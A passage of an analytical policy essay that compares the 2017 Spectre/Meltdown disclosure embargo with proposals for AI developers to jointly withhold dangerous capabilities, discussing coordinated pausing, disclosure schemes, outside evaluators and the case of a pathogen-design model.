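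On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first step on its own. According to the Indian news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to the broadcaster ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model by itself over safety concerns.

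Altman made his promise in response to a rival, but it concerned the one step a company can take alone. Coordinating the pace of progress is harder, because a company that slows down loses business if the others do not. Outside evaluators could make an agreement to slow down easier to trust, since they could see whether each company was keeping to it. But they would need permission to report what they saw to the other companies or a common body, which a commitment to admit evaluators does not by itself give.

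On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Like the promise on evaluators, it commits rivals to similar checks on themselves. If an auditor found a dangerous capability at one company, the accord would not require the other five to hold back similar capabilities of their own.

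### Proposals modelled on vulnerability disclosure

Researchers had already proposed more detailed schemes, several of which borrow from coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how developers could stop work together after one of them finds a dangerous capability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) proposes an early-warning system for capabilities that can be used for both defence and attack. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adapts software vulnerability reporting to faults in AI models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a form that can send one report to many organisations.

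| Proposal | What triggers action | Who is told | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Other developers | Each developer, the developers by agreement, a shared auditor or the law, depending on the version |
| Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities | Evidence that a model has a capability that could threaten public safety | A central coordinator, then selected defenders | The coordinator chooses whom to tell; the defenders choose how to respond |
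| Coordinated flaw disclosure | A model behaves outside its documented purpose and limits | The developer, then the public | The developer, with an independent panel for disputes |
| FLARE-AI | Someone reports a flaw or incident | The developers, coordinators and registries that the reporter selects | The reporter chooses whom to tell; each recipient chooses how to respond |

Only coordinated pausing would have developers hold back together. A developer whose model failed the tests would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause similar work. The developers would then study the capability and add safety measures, and they could resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement signed by developers, a single auditor hired by all of them, and a legal requirement.

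April 2026 suggests how hard the timing would be. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, so a warning from Anthropic would have reached OpenAI when its model was finished or nearly so. OpenAI would have had to withhold a product it had already paid for because a rival's model had failed a test. The scheme also gives the leading developer a reason to avoid failing the tests, because a pause gives slower companies outside the agreement time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett warn that a pause agreed among competitors could break antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals to restrict supply together.

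The scheme proposed by O'Brien and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it doesn't ask anyone to stop. Developers and other finders report evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator, voluntarily or because a law requires it. The coordinator passes important reports to government agencies, other developers or companies that can prepare a defence, much as CERT/CC does in a large vulnerability case. Project Glasswing was a similar but private effort in which Anthropic chose the defenders. A coordinator with a public duty might have included hospitals and water companies before June, but it would have needed Anthropic's consent, or legal powers, to give them the model itself.

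Cattell and colleagues begin with how AI models differ from ordinary software. Users expect a model to make mistakes, so one wrong answer proves little, just as one missed message does not show that a spam filter is broken. A report becomes useful when it shows a pattern of mistakes or an easy way to defeat the filter. Repair is also harder, because a developer may have to retrain the model or change its stated purpose. The developer may also update a model behind an online service without telling users, after which outsiders cannot reproduce the fault.

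They therefore define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's intended purpose and limits. Developers would publish that purpose and those limits in more detailed model cards, which describe what a model is for, and would extend the cards when unforeseen uses became common. Automated checks would help reproduce reported flaws, and an independent panel would settle disputes between the developer and the person who reported the flaw. This would work well for bias or a failed safeguard, but less well for a capability like Mythos Preview's. Its most dangerous skill was not a flaw under this definition, because Anthropic intended the model to find vulnerabilities and gave it to partners for that purpose.

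FLARE-AI lets someone who finds a flaw in an AI model fill in one form and send it to several developers, coordinators and public databases, or download the report without sending it. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Many researchers did not know where to send a report, and the forms had anywhere from seven to 53 fields. Recipients do not normally pass reports on. This matters most for jailbreaks that work on many companies' models, because the finder has to tell each company separately.

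The dispute over Fable 5 shows where such a system might help. Anthropic believed that someone had given the jailbreak to the government, which then told the company about it only verbally. The government acted before Anthropic had seen full evidence of the flaw, unlike in 2017, when the chip makers knew of a flaw and did not tell the government. Sending the same report to Anthropic, the government and OpenAI at the same time would have let all three check Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same. Each could still have reached a different decision about what to do next.

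## Whether the embargo shows that AI competitors could hold a joint decision

No group of competing AI developers has openly agreed to hold back a dangerous capability, so anyone who thinks they could must argue from other industries. The 2017 embargo is an attractive precedent because direct rivals kept it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Rival companies kept a costly secret for about seven months.
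2. Certain conditions made this possible.
3. AI developers share those conditions.
4. AI developers could therefore keep a joint hold.

The embargo shows that competitors can keep such an agreement. It is harder to predict from it that AI developers would keep one, because that prediction depends on how much the vendors gave up by keeping the secret and how closely AI developers' conditions match theirs.

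### Whether silence was costly

The companies kept the secret for nearly all of the planned time, and the later embargoes on Foreshadow and Downfall lasted at least as long, so 2017 was not a fluke. The word "costly" is harder to defend. Intel told the House committee that the response had taken thousands of hours of work across several companies, but that work went into the mitigations, which the companies would have needed even without an embargo.

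Keeping the vulnerabilities secret cost the chip makers little and may have saved them money. Kocher told the National Academies workshop that Spectre had unprecedented implications for companies' liability and reputation, and secrecy delayed those problems. Although AMD could not advertise that its processors were immune to Meltdown, and the Graz researchers risked losing credit for their discovery, these sacrifices were small compared with months of lost sales.

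According to Hastings and Sethumadhavan, the only fail-safe defence against Spectre was to turn off speculative execution altogether, which would have made processors slower. The chip makers could have done that, or stopped selling vulnerable designs until they had better ones. Either would have hurt their business, and they did neither. The record therefore supports a weaker premise, that rivals kept a secret each had good reason to keep.

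### Which conditions mattered

The embargo may have held because of Project Zero's disclosure date, the customers' dependence on the chip makers, the expectation of future cases, the outside researchers' patience and the freedom to keep selling. One case cannot show which of these were necessary.

LeftoverLocals, a later case, offers some evidence that rivals can keep a joint secret without depending on each other, because the GPU makers kept theirs although none of them needed a rival's repair. But every embargo has an end date by definition, and none of the vendors in the later cases seems to have withdrawn a product from sale. An AI hold might have no end date and might also cost developers sales, and the hardware cases don't show whether an agreement would survive either condition.

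A joint decision by AI competitors might also lack the help of outsiders willing to wait. In 2017 two teams delayed publication without having promised to, because security researchers normally report flaws privately. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, found that academics who study attacks on machine learning tended to publish without warning the people who built or used the algorithm. Often they had nobody obvious to warn, since no list existed of which products used which algorithms, and nobody knew how to fix the flaws anyway. AI developers have since set up channels for reports, so the habit may have changed. But developers have no comparable tradition of keeping quiet and waiting when they reproduce a rival's dangerous capability.

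### The conditions side by side

The table compares the 2017 embargo with Anthropic's hold on Claude Mythos Preview, which the company decided on alone, and with a joint hold, of which there is no example yet.

| Condition | 2017 embargo | Anthropic's hold, 2026 | A joint hold by AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is withheld | Details of flaws in products on sale | General access to a model | A capability, a whole model or further development |
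| Revenue forgone | Very little | General sales for 63 days, though partners paid | Anything from a few risky uses to a whole product |
| Fixed end date | 9 January 2018, after extensions | None | None, unless the developers agree on one |
| Who sets the date | Project Zero, after consulting vendors | Anthropic | The developers, an outside body or a government |
| Number of holders | More than seven companies; no full count | One developer; about 50 organisations had access at first | Every developer able to build such a model |
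| Visibility of preparation | Low until the Linux patches of 31 October 2017 | High, since Anthropic announced the model | Potentially high, since a hold need not be secret |
| Rediscovery | Several independent finders, two of whom agreed to wait | A rival's model came close within weeks | Likely, since rivals pursue the same skills; open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks |
| Means of enforcement | Confidentiality agreements for Intel's customers; exclusion from future cases | Anthropic could cut off a user | Weak so far |
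| What one defection releases | The flaw, to everyone, permanently | Access that Anthropic could withdraw | Access to a closed model, or permanent copies of an open one |

Some of these differences favour AI developers. A hold restricts access to a model, which is easier than keeping knowledge secret, as an embargo must. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes how a draft blog post about Mythos leaked through human error and a badly configured publishing system. The draft warned that such models would outpace defenders. A similar leak about Meltdown would have given attackers a head start, but people who read the draft still could not use the model. They learned what a model could achieve, though, which may have encouraged rivals to try.

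Enforcement is a greater problem for a hold than for an embargo. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary on the White House accord of September 2026, points out that the accord's 308 words name no auditors, deadlines or penalties. The 2017 embargo had weak penalties too, but its members had little to gain by breaking it, whereas a developer that breaks a hold could win its rivals' customers.

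Members can check, and therefore trust, a promise not to release a model more easily than a promise not to develop one, because a release is public, whereas outsiders cannot easily see whether a developer is using a withheld model for its own research or training a stronger one.

### The loss of sales

The most serious objection to the argument is that an AI developer gains a product to sell by ending a hold early, whereas a chip maker would have gained almost nothing by publishing early. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. That dilemma is closer to the chip makers' problem over repairing Spectre than to their agreement to keep it secret.

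Whether a company keeps to an agreement depends partly on how much it loses each month by staying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking the agreement would lose a company 60 units of goodwill and future cooperation. If it loses 1 unit a month by staying, as it might in an embargo, it does better to stay when fewer than 60 months remain. If it loses 10 units a month in sales, the limit is six months. A fixed end date helps because the remaining loss shrinks as the date approaches. Without one, each company has to guess how much more it will lose. A company that expects a rival to leave first has a further reason to leave now, since customers who switch to the rival may not come back.

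AI companies' behavior in the autumn of 2026 gives the objection some support. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept launching products within weeks of their leaders endorsing a slower pace. Anthropic, for example, released two new models between 28 September and 7 October. This is weak evidence, because Amodei had proposed slowing down rather than stopping, and nothing suggests that these products exceeded a limit the companies had agreed on.

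The best reply is that a hold need not stop all sales. Anthropic charged its partners for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI sold vetted defenders a cyber model while it delayed Astra. A hold can also advertise a company's other products. In May, Anthropic reported that its restricted project had prompted many other organisations to examine their code with publicly available models. It said customers had used one of these, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic could also publicise successes with the restricted model, such as helping a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. These are Anthropic's claims about its own products, but they make it plausible that the hold earned it customers and a reputation for caution.

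This reply works for a partial, short hold. It depends on finding customers the developer trusts who will pay for the dangerous part of the model. Anthropic also had commercial reasons not to wait long. According to The Decoder, it filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June, shortly before it released Claude Fable 5. A company preparing to sell shares has an interest in growing sales, though the filing does not prove that this determined the release date.

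Offers to hold back an entire product have not yet produced a joint hold. Lawfare discusses a developer that is prepared to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably do the same. The developer gives up nothing until the others accept, and it would need a way to check on them. Competition law is a further obstacle. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that US guidance on sharing threat data does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the timing of releases. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that subscribers had already sued four developers over an alleged deal to slow down.

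### Harms that have no patch

An embargo ends when defenders have a fix, or at least a mitigation. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers not to assume that their field works the same way. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages from 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who had replicated the model, also compared the release to security practice. He objected to a delay of several months because security researchers often wait only about one month.

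Shevlane and Dafoe weigh how much publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers little if they would have made the discovery anyway or cannot apply it, and it helps defenders a lot if a good solution exists and they can spread it easily. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders, because programmers can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and many computers install it automatically.

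In other fields, understanding a threat does not always provide a good defense against it. Scientists have no vaccine for HIV. Knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, but knew of no simple and complete remedy other than to stop using master keys.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles these harder cases because it exploits social habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that a software patch can't change. Automatic detection might require monitoring calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good in a significant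 share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

Their argument strengthens the case for withholding dangerous AI research, but it also leaves the hold without a clear end, because an embargo normally ends when a defence is ready. If no defence is coming, the reasons for the hold are as strong in its fifth year as on its first day, and the developers have to bear the burden throughout.

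The contrast with 2017 is less sharp than it first appears. One of Shevlane and Dafoe's tests is whether a weakness is built into the fundamentals of a system, and Spectre was. The companies still agreed on a date because they accepted mitigations instead of a complete fix, and AI developers could accept partial defences too. Shevlane and Dafoe also wrote when the debate was mainly about fake text, whereas Mythos Preview's most worrying skill concerns software, where they say defence is easiest.

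A hold can also give people time to prepare when no complete defence exists. In July 2026, Altman said that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported. Spring and colleagues repeat the observation that buildings had no weakness to aircraft until someone invented aircraft. A new AI capability can likewise turn an ordinary arrangement into a weakness. Hardening might involve changing such arrangements, which people can do if they hear of the capability early. For example, a bank could stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity.

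But a hold helps only if people use the time to build defences. After 130 days of secrecy over LeftoverLocals, AMD had no finished mitigation for its customers. A hold could also end without finished defences if no one has listed which ones to build.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon publish anyway. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A developer that followed this advice would hold back whenever it wanted everyone to hold back, but it would still lose customers to any rival that reasoned differently.

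### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose several developers build models that find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, and agree to sell the models only to defenders until the most important software is safer. This agreement would resemble the 2017 embargo fairly closely. Each flaw has someone who can repair it, the defenders will pay, and a closed model's developer can cut off a customer who misuses it. The developers could set a date about six months ahead to end the restriction. A much longer hold might achieve little because open-weight models have been following closely behind.

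This hold should end naturally as flaws are fixed, but developers could not wait for every fix. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) noted the same gap.

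These counts probably make the defenders' progress look worse than it was. They include 1,654 duplicates, and Anthropic warned in May that it was likely to miss fixes that maintainers released without announcing them. Companies can also repair their own code faster than volunteers can. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Even so, a hold that lasted until every flaw on the list was fixed would in practice never end.

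The developers would do better to aim for broader changes. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports Anthropic's view that finding flaws one by one never guarantees security, and that defenders should reduce the amount of code an attacker can reach. After Anthropic examined OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, its maintainers released a version that blocked people who had not logged in from reaching about 20% of the code they could reach before. A change like this protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. The members of a hold could list the most valuable such changes, give maintainers money and staff to make them, and release their models on the agreed date.

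The individual flaws would not stay secret for the whole six months. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will shorten its usual 90-day deadline at the start of 2027. AI now helps people write fixes faster, and Anthropic increasingly sees separate models find the same bug. Flaws in critical infrastructure or internet standards may get a longer deadline. The hold could outlast the embargoes on individual flaws, because rediscovering a bug takes much less effort than building another model of the same quality.

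The 2017 case makes it more plausible that developers could jointly hold back such a model for several months. They would still have to resist selling it to the general public, which the chip makers never had to do.

### A model that helps design a pathogen

Suppose a model can help someone with modest training design a virus that existing vaccines do not stop. No company can issue a patch for the human body. Scientists might develop a vaccine against one design, but the model could help produce another, so defenders would have no date by which they could expect to finish.

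A hold would most affect people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A small group of terrorists might need the model, while a government with its own weapons laboratory may not. There is no reason to expect such terrorist groups to disappear in six months.

Developers could lose less revenue than in the software case. Few legitimate customers need help with the most dangerous biology, and a developer can block those answers and sell the rest of the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The chip makers' example is then more relevant than the objection about sales suggests, because AI developers would also keep selling their products while withholding information. But a developer has to withhold the whole model, and lose the revenue from it, if users can get around the safeguards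 or if it cannot separate dangerous biology from ordinary medicine.

A single failure would also do more lasting harm than the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview did, because no developer could recall the design of a virus once someone had copied it. Such a severe danger may at least make developers more careful, which would weaken the unilateralist's curse.

Over a long enough period, however, small risks add up. If there is a 1% chance each month that someone ends the hold, it has a 55% chance of lasting five years and a 30% chance of lasting ten. Developers who never joined the agreement could also end it.

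The members could set a review date instead of an end date. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 resumed it under guidelines, although nobody had made the work harmless. An embargo expires on its date unless the members extend it, but a hold on pathogen design should continue unless they agree to lift it. Otherwise the most impatient developer could end the hold by refusing to extend it. Under this rule, companies would have to accept a restriction with no assured end, and the 2017 embargo provides no evidence that rivals would do so.

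### Who could do what Project Zero did

Project Zero could set a disclosure deadline that none of the chip makers controlled because it had found the flaws itself, in processors already on sale, and could publish without anyone's permission. The vendors also knew its policy and had reason to believe it would follow through. AI has no exact equivalent, because an unreleased model runs on its developer's own computers and outsiders cannot find out what it can do unless the developer lets them test it.

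Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators would remove part of this difficulty. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes it as giving organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, continuing access to a company's systems and training, much like that of employees. Evaluators who worked in several companies could notice that two of the companies had reached the same dangerous capability, which neither company could see alone. But each company could end the evaluators' access, so they would lack Project Zero's independence.

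Evaluators would also need a different kind of threat from Project Zero's, which was to publish if the vendors were slow. That stopped the vendors from keeping the secret indefinitely. With an AI hold, the greater worry is that a developer will release too soon. An evaluator could threaten to expose a developer that did so, but only an authority could forbid the release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for governments to have this power. The US government used a similar power against Fable 5 that month, but the restriction applied to one company and left its rivals free to sell.

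Hastings and Sethumadhavan suggest another model, a body like FINRA, which regulates the American securities industry. FINRA's members are the firms it regulates, and its authority comes from a government agency. A similar body for AI would have the technical knowledge that governments often lack, and could apply one rule to all its members. But it would also give companies that profit from early release a large influence over its decisions, and it could not bind developers in other countries.

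Developers of open-weight models come closest to setting an outside deadline, since they can end a hold by publishing. But the members could not count on advance notice, and a developer outside the agreement would have little reason to delay publication for them.

A finder who negotiates faces pressure to give more time. Project Zero extended its 90-day deadline to more than seven months. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic, which sets deadlines for software maintainers, left some serious reports unpublished past its own limit and gave those maintainers another 30 days. Both delays had a reasonable purpose, since users lacked a defence. An evaluator inside an AI company would hear equally reasonable requests, but often to take less time, because the company has a finished model and customers waiting for it.
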